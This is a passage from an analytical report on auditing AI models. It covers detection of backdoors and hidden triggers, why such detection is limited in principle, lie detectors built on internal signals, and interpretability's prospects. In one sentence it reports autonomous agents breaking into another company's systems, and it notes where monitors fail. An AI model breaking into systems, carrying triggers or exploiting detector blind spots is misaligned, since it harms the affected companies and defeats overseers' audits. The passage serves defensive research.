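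Reese and colleagues describe two better strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when there are other models to compare them with. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input pattern that would set off the misbehaviour. It takes more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. One method, from the research institute SRI, looked for anomalies in attention and attribution patterns. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

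Backdoor detection also has theoretical limits. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that no detector can work against every kind of trigger without assumptions about the attacker, except when the set of possible inputs is very small. They add that detection can still work in specific cases. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes triggers that no test can detect, however much computation it uses.

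A detector can depend heavily on being trained on the right kind of fault. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to recognise lies from the internal signals of four language models. The detectors scored 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on the kind of lie used in training. They averaged 0.67 on other kinds, and more training examples often lowered this score.

Even a developer with full access to its own models makes only limited claims about their faults. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* calls it very unlikely that its models have severe faults that are unknown and pervasive. For unknown faults that appear only in certain contexts, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some of these may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

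### What blocks each claim

| Claim | Cost | Access needed | Meaning of "absent" | Limit of principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not use race | Low | Queries and data on race | Unclear what else should change with race | Data can't settle which proxies are legitimate |
| Relies on disease, not marks | Low for known marks | Queries and varied X-rays | Clear for marks, unclear for disease | No list of shortcuts is known to be complete |
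| Rests on the cited document | Low | Queries and control over the documents | Fairly clear | Two sources may each be enough |
| Has no hidden trigger | Grows exponentially with the trigger's length | Weights, preferably training data | Clear: the input without the trigger | No detector works for every trigger |

Since 2018, progress has mainly made attribution faster. Leave-one-out, for example, now runs more than 300 times faster on long documents. This helps auditors look for suspicious patterns across whole datasets, which could reveal more shortcuts. But more speed would not let an auditor confirm the claims about race, disease or documents. Computing time does limit the search for triggers, but a 300-fold speedup would only cut a 30,000-year search to about 100 years, and adding one more token to the trigger would raise that to 10 million years.

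Researchers have made less progress on defining what it means for an input to be absent. Training with masked inputs helps only with new or retrained models, and no training method can determine which of an applicant's other details should change along with race.

Auditors' access depends more on companies and governments than on better methods. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that competition is making companies more restrictive about their data and models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation conducted after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried it out in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

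More access can also help an auditor catch a company that tampers with its model's answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that sometimes answered a query with its model's response to a different input. A detector that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance (0.50). With access to raw scores and all internal layers, it averaged about 0.69, which is still far from reliable.

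In October 2026, Anthropic reported building a prototype that checks whether outputs really come from a specific set of weights. If outsiders could use such a system, they would know whether the model they audited was the one serving customers. The company has also committed to embedding independent evaluators. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains why these evaluators matter by conceding that in the company's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

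Faster computers and more access don't remove limits of principle, but an auditor can often avoid them by narrowing the claim. For example, others can check the claim "We searched for triggers of up to three words with this method and found none", though it is much weaker than "this model has no hidden trigger".

### Attribution in real audits

Clear examples of input attribution are hard to find in audits and system cards (developers' reports on a model's abilities and safety tests) published in 2025 and 2026. Attribution to a model's internal features does appear. Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, and according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the company's methods, its researchers used gradients to identify which internal features affected the model's behaviour. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding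 suspicion". This uses the same mathematics as a saliency map, but it scores parts of the network instead of parts of the prompt.

Internal evidence can also create unjustified trust. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) proposes measuring whether an audit report relies on internal evidence that belongs to the wrong case. If it does, the evidence makes the report look better supported than it is.

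### Forecasts of reliable detection

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set a goal for Anthropic that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His forecast was more cautious. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). He compared this to an MRI scan for AI.

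His optimism came especially from two kinds of recent results. Researchers had traced some of a model's circuits, groups of internal features that work together. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". But they had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. In another exercise, one team secretly gave a model a fault and several others looked for it. More than one team found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that the tools can help people find a fault they know exists, which is easier than certifying an ordinary model.

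Some people, including researchers in the field, doubted that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chose specific safety problems and measured its progress by experiment.

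Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that over the past year the team had shifted substantially from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks to work that could improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer faults. The team also uses interpretability to investigate what caused actual misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems.

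Use of the tools has grown. In May 2026, Anthropic promised to include interpretability findings in its assessments of its models' behaviour by October 1. On October 19, it reported that all its recent system cards contained such evidence. It had also tested its methods on deliberately faulty models, but less extensively than intended. It then retired the broader goal that included these promises while it reconsidered which goals were most effective.

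These reports show how often Anthropic uses interpretability, but not what share of problems it detects. Measuring that share would require many models with known faults of different kinds, and investigators who don't know which models are faulty. Without such a test, nobody can say that interpretability reliably detects most problems. The 2027 goal therefore looks unlikely to be met on time, though Amodei's longer forecast could still come true. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

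Success would help with some of the four claims more than others. If auditors could reliably find a network's internal signal for race, they could switch it off and see how many decisions changed, whichever columns the signal came from. Someone would still have to decide which uses of the district were legitimate. Hidden triggers would remain the hardest case, because a method that detects most problems could still miss one an attacker had designed to escape it.
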